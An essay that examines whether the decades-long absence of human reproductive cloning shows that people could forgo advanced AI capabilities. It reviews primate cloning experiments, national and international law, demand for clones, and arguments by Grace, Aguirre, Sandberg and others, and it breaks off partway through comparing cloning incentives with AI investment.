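# Human reproductive cloning as a precedent for forgoing AI capabilities

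## What the argument claims and who makes it

Reproductive cloning means making a child who has the same nuclear genes as a living or dead person. It became a public issue in February 1997, when Ian Wilmut's team at the Roslin Institute in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult body cell. Nearly thirty years later, there is still no confirmed case of a cloned human. Some writers who want to slow or stop the development of advanced AI treat that absence as evidence that people can forgo a technology that is possible and valuable, and so could perhaps forgo some kinds of AI too.

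Scientists cloned Dolly the sheep by somatic cell nuclear transfer (SCNT). In SCNT, a scientist removes an egg's nucleus, the compartment that holds most of its DNA, and replaces it with the nucleus of a somatic cell, which is any ordinary cell of the body. An electric current then starts the egg dividing, and the scientist transfers the resulting embryo to a womb. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cloning* entry, Dolly's egg came from a Blackface ewe and her nucleus from the mammary gland of a six-year-old Finn Dorset. About five months after the transfer, a lamb was born with the Finn Dorset's white face. The genetic match is not quite complete, because mitochondria, the small bodies that power a cell, carry a little DNA of their own and come from the egg.

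Research cloning, also called therapeutic cloning, starts the same way as reproductive cloning, but scientists study the embryo or take stem cells from it instead of transferring it to a womb. Laboratories have made cloned human embryos for this purpose, so the world has gone without cloned children, not all human cloning.

### Grace's list

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) of the research group AI Impacts disputes the assumption that technology follows a set path and that trying to slow any part of it is both futile and extreme. She had often met this assumption among people who fear advanced AI. As evidence against it, she lists ten kinds of technology that she guesses have substantial economic value, and that have still progressed far more slowly than they could have because people worried about safety or ethics. The list includes nuclear energy, fracking, geoengineering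 and vaccines against strep A, for which American regulators barred human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s.

Grace gives human cloning only three words, in the sixth entry, on human reproductive innovation, which also covers the genetic manipulation of humans. Her one substantial comment there is about genetic manipulation, which she writes is "barely pursued across different countries, without explicit coordination", even though it would make those countries more competitive. She makes no such claim about cloning. The difference matters because many people who doubt that anyone could hold back on AI have competition between states in mind, and the entry gives no reason to think that states ever felt that pressure over cloning.

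Grace hedges throughout. She wonders whether the weapons on her list "just aren't useful", and she ends the essay saying she is undecided about whether any near-term attempt to slow AI would be a good idea. She does object to dismissing the idea without thinking about it.

Grace's wider claim is that restraint can come about without the treaty people tend to picture, one that every government signs and has a reason to break. A great deal of coordinated behaviour arises without one. Hardly anyone eats sand, because hardly anyone gains by it, and hardly anyone wears Victorian clothes in the street, even among people who like them, because it isn't socially accepted. Norms about acceptable speech can outlast agreement with the reasons for them, since people who fail to enforce the norms also risk punishment. Separate national rules can also add up to a worldwide one if governments with similar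 interests write similar laws. Her impression is that countries with quite different cultures have arrived at similar kinds of caution. Cloning fits this part of her account well, since many countries have outlawed it, each under its own law.

Some of the examples are stronger evidence than others, though. Going without sand requires no sacrifice, but going without something that many people want is harder. Much of the argument about cloning depends on whether cloning is more like the sand or the Victorian clothes.

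### The prediction that failed

The view Grace opposes was often stated with confidence in the years after Dolly. In 2024 Dave Karpf, a media scholar reading through the back issues of the technology magazine WIRED, described how its writers treated human cloning between 1997 and 2002. President Clinton had declared a moratorium on federal funding for the research, and WIRED's contributors assumed this would only hand the work to a private "rogue lab" or to China. In June 1997 Nathan Myhrvold, then Microsoft's chief technology officer, called fear of clones a form of racism. The March 1998 cover showed a blond child named Katy, supposedly a clone born in 1999; the story inside was fiction, carefully made to look real. In the same issue Richard Seed, a physicist who had announced that he would clone a human before any law could stop him, wrote: "Cloning is inevitable. If I don't do it, someone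 else will." By February 2001 WIRED was promising on its cover that there would be a human clone within twelve months. The president of one cloning company told the magazine's reporter that somebody had surely done it already, because it was "too bloody easy". His company lost a patent dispute in 2003 and shut down.

Karpf blames a picture of science in which a lone genius breaks the rules and everyone else adapts. In the Katy story, a whole research team at the University of Pennsylvania deceives its ethics board for years. Karpf finds this absurd because every member would be risking a career on a procedure that had taken 277 tries to produce one sheep. He also did not expect private investors to step in, since they accept known risks but avoid basic research, where the odds are unknown. His lesson for AI is that "inevitable" is a rhetorical device. It shifts the discussion from whether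 to build something to when, and it lets people avoid explaining why the thing is desirable. He sees the same device in the suggestion by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that if his company does not build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most mental work, someone else will.

The cloning case is a very good example of overconfident forecasting, but it is more mixed evidence of restraint than Karpf allows. If human cloning failed to arrive partly because it was difficult, expensive and short of investors, then some of the apparent restraint was due to these obstacles rather than a choice to forgo it. Karpf would presumably answer that funding is itself a public decision. That is fair, but it helps less with AI, where private companies are already funding the race.

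Within months of Dolly, at least one prominent opponent of cloning was treating it as a test of whether a public body could refuse a technology at all. The American bioethicist Leon Kass wrote in *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1997) that many people repelled by cloning felt there was "probably nothing we can do to prevent it from happening", and that this made it all the more revolting. Kass based his objection on what cloning would do to procreation and the family, but he also doubted that the national bioethics commission, which Clinton had given ninety days to report, would stand in its way. He thought such bodies habitually approved every technical innovation put before them.

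### Later uses, for and against

Anthony Aguirre (2023), in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, puts human cloning first among the technologies that humanity chose not to develop or stopped advancing. He also names germline engineering (heritable changes to human genes), eugenics and advanced bioweapons. Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wants people to make the same choice about superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans at nearly all mental work. He proposes to do this mainly by capping compute, the computing power used to train or run an AI system. The 2025 revision of the essay sets the initial caps at $10^{27}$ operations for training and $10^{20}$ operations per second for running.

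Aguirre is more careful in a footnote to that revision than in the list. He writes that armies of cloned supersoldiers are probably possible, but that militaries have "chosen not to do this, rather than being prevented by others". He concedes that the record of stopping major powers from getting a technology they strongly want is not great. As he uses it, then, the cloning precedent supports only the first step of the plan, in which at least the United States and China each decide for themselves against superintelligence. The next step, an international agreement with a way for parties to verify each other's compliance, needs other support.

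Forecasters have also used the case. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) lists human cloning since the 1990s among technologies that people invented but never deployed, or never deployed to their potential, to support its argument that society might slow AI on purpose. The category is loose because it includes technologies held back by "random events" as well as by safety concerns and cultural taboos, and people can't copy a random event as a method.

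The same history can also serve as a warning against pausing AI. The voluntary moratorium on recombinant DNA research ended soon after it began in 1974, but the bans on human cloning became law with no end date. An opponent of a pause can argue that a moratorium on AI would also last indefinitely, because governments would want proof of safety before lifting it and nobody knows how to supply that proof. The world might then forgo decades of wealth and medical progress. And as computing got cheaper, enforcing the moratorium might require global surveillance that nobody should want.

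This objection accepts most of what advocates of restraint say about cloning, but warns that following the cloning model might lead to a permanent halt, which is more than they want. Grace finds a permanent halt implausible and thinks any delay is probably finite by default. Aguirre wants to keep open the option of building more powerful systems later, with strong safety guarantees.

### Four premises and two conclusions

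The argument is easier to test as a list of premises:

1. Human reproductive cloning was feasible, or a serious effort would have made it so.
2. It was valuable to someone who was in a position to pursue it.
3. People declined it by choice, over its ethics or safety, and not from inability or lack of interest.
4. AI is similar to cloning in the respects that decide whether restraint can hold.

The weak conclusion is that the inevitability thesis is false as a universal law. The thesis is that someone will build any technology that is possible and valuable, so a single counterexample refutes it. A counterexample is any feasible, valuable technology that nobody has built. Strictly speaking, the reason nobody has built it doesn't matter.

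The strong conclusion is that people can also forgo AI capabilities, that is, not build systems beyond some level or of some kind. This requires all four premises to be true, and the motive now matters a great deal, because a technology that stalled through neglect or bad luck offers no guidance to someone who wants to hold one back on purpose.

Even the weak conclusion is limited, because the cloning case covers only a few decades. In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture", which holds that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Thirty years without a cloned child certainly refute the WIRED cover and, for practical purposes, Richard Seed's boast, but they don't refute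 the conjecture, which sets no date. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that cloning other mammals has become routine in several countries, and takes this as a reason to believe that human cloning will follow at some point. The case is therefore evidence only against inevitability on a short timetable. That is still useful, because a few decades is far more delay than most advocates of slowing AI expect to get, and Grace complains that people in this debate treat any delay short of forever as no delay at all.

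Sandberg also gives a reason to doubt the premise that human reproductive cloning is valuable. In his survey of attempts to ban technologies, he counts cloning among the successes and attributes this to very low demand. If he is right, cloning is not a counterexample to the inevitability thesis, which covers only valuable technologies.

How closely AI resembles cloning depends on which features matter. Sandberg says bans can work where the infrastructure is large, expensive and visible, where few people want the technology, or where there is a single point of decision and enforcement. Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, suggests different conditions in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). He thinks states and firms have found it easier to hold back alone when developing a working product was long and uncertain with nothing profitable along the way, when one institution owned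 the whole line of work, or when the public disliked the idea. He judges these features weak or absent in AI.

The conditions that make restraint feasible may also change. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that governments could lose the option of restraining AI even if there is wide agreement by then that they should. Chips are spreading to more countries, researchers keep publishing better ways to train a model across scattered computers, and companies are racing to automate AI research. The strong conclusion, like the weak one, should therefore say when it applies, because restraint that is feasible this year may not be feasible in five years.

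### One success out of how many?

The kind of case that would support the strong conclusion is what AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* calls a resisted technological temptation. This is a situation in which some actor might have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but did not pursue it because of concerns about downsides that would not directly affect that actor. A fertility doctor who avoided cloning out of concern for the child would fit this definition, but one who avoided it for fear of prison would not quite fit, because prison would affect the doctor directly. The law against cloning may itself have come from other people's concern for the child.

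AI Impacts' October 2023 list of candidates, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, does not include cloning. It has three investigated cases: geoengineering, nuclear power, and vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. It also includes the genetic engineering of humans, but only among the plausible cases that the group had not investigated.

Even the investigated cases are weaker evidence than their size suggests. Geoengineering might be worth one to ten trillion dollars a year by mid-century, but it is unclear who could have received the money. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* gives this as the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. For cloning, it is easy to identify people who might have wanted it, such as an infertile couple or parents who had lost a child, but hard to show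 that they would have gained much.

Maas has compiled a much broader longlist of about 160 candidate cases of technological delay, restraint and abandonment, many of which, he says, need much further analysis. The list includes the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, most of which ended in abandonment. It also includes mechanised sawmills, which went unbuilt in England for centuries because people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them, and the flying shuttle, which nobody invented until 1733, apparently because nobody had thought of it. Maas writes in Verfassungsblog that the restraint seems to reflect genuine concern over risks, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure in only a few cases. He also thinks any count will miss some cases, because unbuilt technologies leave thin records and later observers tend to assume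 that an abandoned project could never have worked.

The list of 160 or so cases can't show how often people hold back, because it includes only cases where somebody did or seemed to, and nobody knows how often people gave in to temptation over the same period. Choosing cloning from the list makes the problem worse, because advocates cite it precisely because nobody is known to have gone ahead while others abstained. One such case can show that restraint is possible under some conditions, but not how common those conditions are.

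Sandberg also lists many failed attempts to restrict technologies. The American government tried and failed to limit the spread of strong encryption in the 1990s, and file sharing has continued despite years of prosecution. Recreational drugs are the most instructive case because Grace and Sandberg classify them differently. Grace counts their development among the things that caution has slowed. Sandberg counts them among the failed bans because production and use are widespread, though he grants that scientific research on them fell drastically. Both seem right, since laws slow researchers and businesses, who work in the open and need funding, much more than they slow people who are already breaking the law.

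Anyone who applies a precedent to AI has to say whether the aim is to slow the field down or to ensure that nobody builds the technology. None of the bans Sandberg looked at was completely effective. A few failures are tolerable for most technologies, but they may not be for AI. As AI Impacts points out, a single powerful system might pose a global risk, in which case rules that worked as well as those on nuclear power would still not be enough.

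## Whether human cloning was possible and was declined by choice

People can only decline to do what they could have done. In 1997 nobody knew whether Dolly's method would work in humans, and experiments over the next twenty years suggest that it would not have worked for most of that time. Most of the bans, and the most publicized announcements of plans to clone a human, came before anyone had cloned a monkey from a body cell.

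### The record of experiments

Scientific American's *A Clone in Sheep's Clothing* reports that Wilmut's team reconstructed 277 eggs to produce Dolly. About nine in ten stopped developing too early to go into a womb, which left 29 embryos to transfer. One lamb is therefore a success rate of 0.4% per egg, or 3.4% per embryo transferred. Rates per embryo transferred look much better because they leave out the early failures.

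Other mammals followed, but primates proved harder, and for almost two years a fraud made human research cloning appear to work. In 2004 Woo-Suk Hwang, a stem cell scientist at Seoul National University, claimed to have cloned human embryos and taken stem cells from them. A year later he claimed eleven more cell lines from 185 eggs. By December 2005 it was clear that he had fabricated the results, and nobody else had derived a stem cell line from a cloned human embryo. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a Korean ethics committee found he had pressured junior members of his laboratory to donate eggs.

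Shoukhrat Mitalipov's group in Oregon made stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013. Henry Greely (2020) writes in *Human reproductive cloning* that the group had used more than 15,000 monkey eggs by then. Mitalipov had made stem cells from cloned monkey embryos in 2007 but had never produced a cloned monkey. In one attempt, according to The New Atlantis' *Ethics, Recent Developments, and the Case for Action*, his team transferred 67 cloned embryos into ten rhesus females, which led to five pregnancies. Only one fetus developed a detectable heartbeat, and it was miscarried at 81 days, about halfway to term.

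The same group did better with human eggs, at least up to the blastocyst, the stage at about five days when scientists can extract stem cells. Scientific American's *Patient-Specific Human Embryonic Stem Cells Created by Cloning* reports that one cell line took 15 eggs and another took 5. The team's own paper, *Human embryonic stem cells derived by somatic cell nuclear transfer* (2013), mentions lines from as few as two eggs. But producing a blastocyst does not show that the technique could produce a baby, and Mitalipov's colleague Masahito Tachibana said a later publication would explain why it could not.

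The main obstacle is that a body cell's DNA carries chemical marks that switch genes on and off to suit that type of cell, such as a skin cell. The egg has to erase those marks and restore an embryo's pattern within a few cell divisions, and it usually does so incompletely. A team at the Institute of Neuroscience in Shanghai got further by treating the embryos with two substances that loosen or remove some of the marks. In January 2018 it announced the first primates cloned from body cells, two long-tailed macaques. Axios' *Remember Dolly?* (2018) reports that 79 embryos and 21 surrogates led to six pregnancies and two live births.

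Those two monkeys were copies of a fetus. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' announcement, *Meet Zhong Zhong and Hua Hua, the First Monkey Clones* (2018), reports that clones made from adult cells lived for only a few hours. This was a serious gap, since most people who imagine cloning a human want to copy somebody who has already been born. The same institute closed that gap a year later. *Cloning of a gene-edited macaque monkey by somatic cell nuclear transfer* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2019) describes five live births from 325 embryos made with skin cells from a 16-month-old monkey. All five were alive when the team submitted the paper, the oldest at 141 days.

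The method worked poorly even in a closely related species. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reprogramming mechanism dissection and trophoblast replacement application*, transferred 484 cloned rhesus embryos and got one live birth, and that infant died within a day. The placentas from cloned pregnancies were overgrown and calcified, so the team moved the inner cells of a cloned embryo, which become the body, into the outer shell of an ordinary fertilised embryo, which becomes the placenta. This produced one healthy male, who was more than two years old when the paper was written.

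| Experiment | Embryos transferred | Surrogates | Pregnancies | Live births | Births per embryo transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhesus, Oregon (reported 2010) | 67 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| Long-tailed macaque, fetal cells (2018) | 79 | 21 | 6 | 2 | 2.5% |
| Long-tailed macaque, young adult's cells (2019) | 325 | 65 | 16 | 5 | 1.5% |
| Rhesus, same method (2024) | 484 | 96 | 22 | 1, died within a day | 0.2% |
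| Rhesus, replacement placenta (2024) | 11 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 9.1% |

The 9.1% in the last row overstates the new method's success, because the team made 113 cloned embryos and transferred only 11. Per embryo made, the rate was 0.9%. All of these rates are based on very few births. With two births from 79 embryos, for example, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3% to 9%.

### What such rates would mean for people

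If a clinic matched the results of the two successful macaque experiments, each live birth would take roughly 40 to 65 embryos, 10 to 13 surrogate mothers and three pregnancies, two of which would fail. Each macaque surrogate received about four or five embryos at once, so a doctor who transferred fewer to avoid multiple pregnancies would need more women. If humans turned out to be more like rhesus monkeys, nearly a hundred women might receive embryos to produce one child, who would die the next day.

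The number of eggs needed is harder to estimate. The Shanghai team transferred macaque embryos when they had only two to eight cells, so 40 to 65 embryos would need at least that many eggs, or three to five donors at 15 eggs each. Human clinics might prefer to wait until the embryos became blastocysts, which would exclude many that could not develop. *Lessons Learned from Somatic Cell Nuclear Transfer* (Gouveia, Huyser and colleagues, 2020) estimates that realistically about 10% of cloned human eggs would reach that stage, so a donor of 15 eggs would supply one or two usable embryos. Every donor would go through hormone treatment and an invasive procedure to collect the eggs, with no medical benefit.

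Cloned children would be at risk too. The New Atlantis cites a survey of published studies in which a median of 44% of cloned cattle had defects after birth, though the figure for mice and pigs was usually 10% or less. Common problems included kidney disorders, liver fibrosis and heart defects. Handling embryos in a dish, rather than cloning itself, may cause some of these problems, and the five cloned macaques born in 2019 survived. Even so, nobody has ever been able to promise that the first human clone would be healthy.

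Human reproductive cloning has not been feasible as a medical service. It has probably been feasible as a stunt since 2018, for a skilled and well-funded group willing to put dozens of women through failed embryo transfers and miscarriages. The argument's first premise counts cloning as possible even if it would take a serious effort, so the premise is probably true of recent years. It is doubtful for the years right after Dolly, because a capable laboratory tried for more than a decade to clone a monkey and failed.

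### The people who said they would do it

The people who first volunteered to clone a human lacked the skills to do it. According to Greely, Richard Seed, who had called cloning inevitable, seems to have done nothing. Two fertility doctors, Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos, promised a human clone within two years. Both said they had started pregnancies, but neither ever announced a birth. Zavos was still describing his efforts in 2008, when few people were still listening.

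The Raëlians, a religious movement whose members believe aliens created humanity, went further. About three months after the news of Dolly, they founded a company called Clonaid, with the chemist Brigitte Boisselier in charge. It ran a laboratory in Nitro, West Virginia, until the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stopped it. Clonaid then moved to the Bahamas, announced the birth of a cloned girl named Eve in December 2002, and by 2004 claimed 14 cloned children. It never allowed independent tests, and hardly anyone believes its claims.

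The FDA's action is one of the few known cases of a government stopping a project to clone a human. It is weak evidence that enforcement prevented a birth, because Clonaid continued elsewhere and still produced no proven clone. In the early 2000s, some people were willing to clone a human but unable to. Since 2013, and more so since 2018, a few laboratories have probably had most of the necessary skill, and none is known to have tried. Only this later period tests restraint, and it has lasted only thirteen years if counted from the cloned human embryos, or less than nine if counted from the monkeys.

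### The law

More than thirty countries banned reproductive cloning within a few years of Dolly. A Council of Europe protocol, opened for signature in 1998, forbids creating a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead, but binds only the states that ratify it.

No worldwide treaty bans human reproductive cloning. France and Germany proposed one in 2001 that would have covered only reproductive cloning, which hardly any government defended. It failed because the United States and others insisted on banning research cloning as well. Instead, the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration in March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It calls on states to prohibit all human cloning incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. Accounts of the declaration are often wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits it to UNESCO, the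 UN's scientific and cultural agency, and Gouveia and colleagues describe it as a ban. The United Kingdom and China voted against it to protect research cloning, so the split vote does not show that any government supported reproductive cloning.

A 2021 amendment to China's criminal code made it a crime to implant a cloned or gene-edited human embryo in a person or an animal, with up to seven years in prison in the most serious cases. The United States has no federal law against reproductive cloning. The House of Representatives passed bans in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate never passed one. Some states have their own bans, and the FDA maintains that any attempt requires its permission.

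Greely points out that many countries have never banned reproductive cloning, so a determined group could presumably find somewhere to attempt it.

### Greely's puzzle

Greely found it unsurprising that the cloners of the early 2000s failed, but he was puzzled that nobody replaced them. By February 2020, scientists had known for nearly seven years that human embryos could be cloned, and for two years that cloned monkey embryos could develop into monkeys. Yet nobody had even announced a plan to make a cloned baby. There were still grieving parents and ambitious young scientists, and there were more billionaires than before, some of them openly pursuing immortality. Greely called the lack of successors "a real mystery" and invited readers to solve it.

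Legal bans alone are unlikely to explain the absence of human cloning announcements in 2015. The laws had not changed much in two decades, and most of them were already in force in 2001, when Antinori, Zavos and Clonaid were making their announcements.

Fear for one's career probably matters more, because the people who can do this now have careers to lose. Seed had no cloning laboratory to lose, but Mitalipov depended on a university and on egg donors who answered its advertisements. He also kept a separate laboratory for work funded by the National Institutes of Health. The skills are also scarce. Liu Zhen, who led the bench work on the first cloned macaques, spent three years practising the procedure. A rogue would need to recruit someone like Liu, then doctors, donors and surrogates, most of whom would disapprove. The New Atlantis describes American polls as showing "consistent and overwhelming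 opposition" to cloning children, and says the practice has no place on any respectable research agenda.

Better alternatives also drew scientists away from cloning. In 2006 the Japanese scientist Shinya Yamanaka turned ordinary mouse cells into something close to embryonic stem cells, and a year later he and James Thomson did the same with human cells. Making these induced pluripotent stem cells requires no eggs or embryos, so most laboratories abandoned research cloning for them. They don't offer a way to have a baby, but the switch left fewer people who knew how to clone human embryos. Gene editing then replaced cloning as the technology that excited and alarmed people, and Greely asked why anyone would settle for a copy when they could try to make an improved version.

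In Live Science's *Why haven't we cloned a human yet?*, Greely sounds less puzzled. He says there is no good reason to make human clones, that stem cells made from skin have replaced cloned embryos, and that the subject may have stopped being "sexy". This is close to Sandberg's explanation that demand is low.

The case of He Jiankui is the best evidence for separating these explanations. In November 2018 the public learned that He, a Chinese scientist, had edited human embryos that became twin girls; a third child was born some months later. He broke a taboo at least as strong as the one on cloning, in the same year that researchers in Shanghai announced their cloned monkeys. So at least one trained scientist was willing to risk disgrace to be the first to do something like this, and he chose editing. One case can't prove much, but it suggests that general caution about reproductive technology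 was not enough to stop everyone, and that the taboo on cloning held that year partly because fewer people were tempted to break it. The three-year prison sentence He received may well deter others, but it came at the end of 2019 and can't explain the absence of human cloning before then.

Declining to clone because of the danger to the child is hard to classify as either restraint or inability. A doctor who declines because a clone might suffer is showing restraint, but one who declines because 64 of 65 embryos will fail is closer to being unable to do it. The same experimental results support both motives, and a doctor may well have both.

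Any of these causes might have been enough on its own to prevent human cloning. If every country repealed its ban, a clinic would still face very low success rates and few customers. If cloning became safe, the law and public opposition would still be obstacles in many places. We therefore can't infer much about the strength of any one cause from the absence of cloned children. We would expect that absence if moral restraint were very strong, but also if it were weak and few people wanted to clone.

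The third premise, that people declined by choice, is therefore partly supported. People did show restraint, since scientists who made cloned human embryos did not transfer them to a uterus, and governments wrote laws against reproductive cloning for reasons of ethics and safety. But nobody has seen that restraint hold when the procedure was safe and people were eager to buy it.

### A use forgone, and a capability kept

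Governments and scientific bodies mostly set the limit at pregnancy. The International Society for Stem Cell Research, for example, recommends a ban on putting a cloned human embryo into a uterus. Britain has allowed research cloning, which stops before that step, under licence since 2001, and American scientists may do it with private money but not federal funds. Some countries forbid research cloning too, but enough allow it for the work to continue.

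Cloning has continued on a small scale. In South Korea, Lee, Lee and colleagues made stem cells by cloning with frozen human eggs (*Cryopreserved Human Oocytes and Cord Blood Cells*, 2020). In Japan, Matoba, Kurotaki and colleagues used an improved version of the method on marmosets (*Derivation of embryonic stem cells from cloned blastocysts*, 2025). Companies clone pets, livestock and polo ponies. *Endangered Przewalski's Horse, Equus przewalskii, Cloned from Historically Cryopreserved Cells* describes how conservationists sent frozen cells from an endangered wild horse to one such company in Texas, which transferred 11 cloned embryos to 11 domestic mares.

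Each of these projects keeps the technique in use or improves it. The remaining step is to transfer an embryo into a womb, which fertility clinics do every day with ordinary embryos. So people have forgone one use of cloning, while the underlying capability has kept growing.

This weakens the precedent for the people who cite it most. Aguirre wants companies not to build superintelligence, rather than to build it and refrain from certain uses. The closest equivalent in cloning would have been a worldwide ban on making any cloned human embryos. Some governments sought that ban at the UN, and others refused because they wanted the research. Cloning is a better precedent for a rule such as "develop the model, but never connect it to nuclear weapons". Even for that kind of rule, cloning had a more obvious place to draw the line, because an embryo in a dish can't become a child unless a woman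 agrees to carry it.

### How firm the line is in 2026

In March 2026 *MIT Technology Review* reported that John Schloendorn, founder of the Californian startup R3 Bio, had pitched "brainless clones" as spare bodies for ageing or ill people. Tangermann's *A Startup Has Been Quietly Pitching Cloned Human Bodies* summarises the report and the company's response. R3 Bio's public project was to grow monkey "organ sacks" without brains as an alternative to animal testing. The company called any allegation that it intended to create human clones "categorically false", though its cofounder Alice Gilman reserved the right to hold "hypothetical futuristic discussions" on the subject. Its website, quoted in Improbable Research's *How to Not Say No, Corporately*, says the company works with microscopic structures in cell culture and not with live primates.

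Whatever the company intends, the idea it denies poses a new challenge to the old objections. Much of the case against reproductive cloning concerns the child, who might be sick or grow up being compared with the person who was cloned. A body without a brain would have no such life to damage, and the buyer would be a rich person who wants to avoid death, a much stronger motive than wanting a genetic copy. The idea is still very far from practical. Jose Cibelli, one of the first to try to clone human embryos, told the magazine there were "so many barriers", including the law, safety and the lack of an artificial womb. Without an artificial womb, somebody would have to persuade a woman to carry a fetus that was certain to be abnormal.

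People are pushing more openly for embryo editing than for cloning. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reports on Origin Genomics, a New York startup that wants to show the benefits of repairing disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks. Its founder, Cathy Tie, is publicly arguing for something that sent He Jiankui to prison seven years ago, while nobody of similar standing is arguing for cloning children.

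Gene editing and cloning may not stay separate, however. Breeders already combine them in pigs and cattle by editing an animal's cells and then cloning from them. The macaques of 2019 were clones of an edited monkey. The Harvard geneticist George Church told Live Science that this route allows precise changes to more genes at once than editing the body's cells directly. If countries began to allow edited children, some parents and clinics would have a practical reason to want cloning, a reason they have lacked since Dolly.

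## How the incentives to clone compare with the incentives to build AI

The possible customers most often named for human cloning are infertile couples, bereaved parents, the very rich, and parents or governments hoping to reproduce an exceptional talent. The premise that cloning was valuable holds only if some of them wanted it enough to pay for it and someone able to supply it stood to gain.

### Who would want a clone

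The most ordinary reason to clone is infertility. A man who makes no sperm could have a child with his own nuclear genes, carried by his wife. But most infertile couples can already have a child through in vitro fertilisation, with donated eggs or sperm if necessary, at far less risk. That leaves people who can't use their own eggs or sperm and are unwilling to use a donor's.

Greely calls bereaved parents "a favorite sympathetic example" of would-be cloners. WIRED's February 2001 cover story featured a rich father who wanted his dead son back and was ready to ignore the ethical objections. Karpf points out in *the myth of technological inevitability* that the man never got his son back. In the Genetic Literacy Project's *Will 'common sense' keep us from making human clones?*, Robin Lovell-Badge, a stem cell scientist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, says that a clone of a dead child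 or spouse would clearly be a different person, and that this would make the loss more traumatic for everyone.

The very rich might want to copy themselves. In the 1997 essay where he called fear of clones racist, Nathan Myhrvold compared this to naming a son after his father and asked why the law should care. People might also clone out of curiosity or affection. According to the forum thread *Ask LW*, the economist Bryan Caplan has expressed interest in cloning himself, largely because identical twins tend to be grateful for their special bond. The person who started the thread thought whoever cloned a human first would gain money and publicity for their next biotech venture. Another participant called the whole idea "pretty useless".

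Anyone who cloned a great scientist or soldier would get a baby and have to wait about twenty years to see how the child turned out. They might well be disappointed, because a clone shares only the original's genes. Greely told Live Science that we have all met identical twins, so we know that clones are different people.

Like Greely, Lovell-Badge has yet to hear a good reason to clone a human. The one theoretical benefit Greely could think of was a supply of genetically identical people for research, which he called an ethical non-starter. A biologist wrote in Prospect's *The cloning clowns* (2003) that most colleagues saw reproductive cloning as far removed from practical use. These are expert judgements about whether cloning would give people what they hope for, but people also buy things that experts think pointless, such as cloned pets.

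### What animal cloning shows about demand

Lovell-Badge says cloning won't bring back a pet either, but pet owners have been buying clones for years. Viagen, a Texas company, charges $50,000 to clone a dog or a cat and tells customers the clone should share many of the original's attributes, including its temperament. *How Much Does It Cost To Clone A Horse?* (Aston, 2026), a post on the company's blog, lists a price of $85,000 for a cloned horse, with half due on signing and a full refund if the company can't deliver a healthy foal.

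Pet cloning prices have not fallen the way prices do in a booming industry. In 2016 Viagen charged $50,000 for a puppy and $25,000 for a kitten, dvm360 reported. The price of a dog has not changed in the decade since, and the price of a cat has doubled. Cheaper methods may be coming. China Daily's *Dog-cloning innovation cheaper, more efficient* (2026) describes one that a team in Shaanxi province has developed.

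The market is also small. Dallas Innovates reports that Viagen has cloned thousands of animals, of more than 15 species, in 25 years. If that means 5,000 animals at $50,000 each, its revenue over that period was $250 million. Many owners seem to want the option of cloning a pet more than they want the clone. In January 2018 a Viagen manager said the company was storing thousands of cell lines, when it had cloned only a little over a hundred cats and dogs.

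Cloning animals that compete or work is a different business. Gwern's *'cloning' directory* lists reports of camels cloned for racing and beauty pageants. It also includes the case of a Montana man who wanted a clone enough to break the law. He used a cloned wild sheep in a scheme to breed giant hybrid sheep for captive hunting, and received a federal sentence for wildlife trafficking.

The largest investment in cloning so far is in dogs. In October 2026, Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril, and Ben Lamm, whose company Colossal Biosciences now owns Viagen, launched Warhound with $200 million (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Palmer Luckey teams with dire wolf billionaire Ben Lamm*). Warhound plans to store cells from the best military dogs after they finish training, then clone the dogs and edit out common health problems (Rao, 2026, *Give a dog a clone*). *Warhound Raises $200m to Engineer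 Military Working Dogs* (Fox and Lion, 2026) gives a valuation of $1.2 billion and lists In-Q-Tel, the venture fund that serves American intelligence agencies, among the investors. Warhound has not produced any dogs yet, and its first clones are due in early 2027.

Some investors and at least one arm of a government will pay for copies of proven talent, but most of what makes this attractive in dogs would be missing in people. Warhound will own its puppies and can discard the ones that disappoint. It also plans to give them standardised training from as young as two weeks old, according to *Inside Warhound’s plan to engineer a better military working dog* (Terrill, 2026). Doing that to hundreds of children would require something like a prison.

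The premise that cloning was valuable is therefore true in a weak sense. Some people would probably have paid a lot for a cloned child, and the pet-cloning market suggests that some of them would have gone ahead even after being told it wouldn't work. But there is no sign that the world gave up a large industry.

### Barnett's list

In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued against a long pause on AI. A defender of the idea responded that a strong taboo would form around building AGI once the world accepted that it would probably cause extinction. The defender compared this to human cloning, saying that no police state had been needed to keep the number of human clones at zero. Barnett replied that a taboo lasting decades was possible but not probable, and listed ways in which AI differs from cloning.

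His first point was that several well-funded companies were already trying hard to build AGI, and he doubted that this had ever been true of human cloning. The gap is now much larger. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026). At that rate, OpenAI takes in Viagen's hypothetical $250 million in less than two days. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together plan up to $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, based on figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026).

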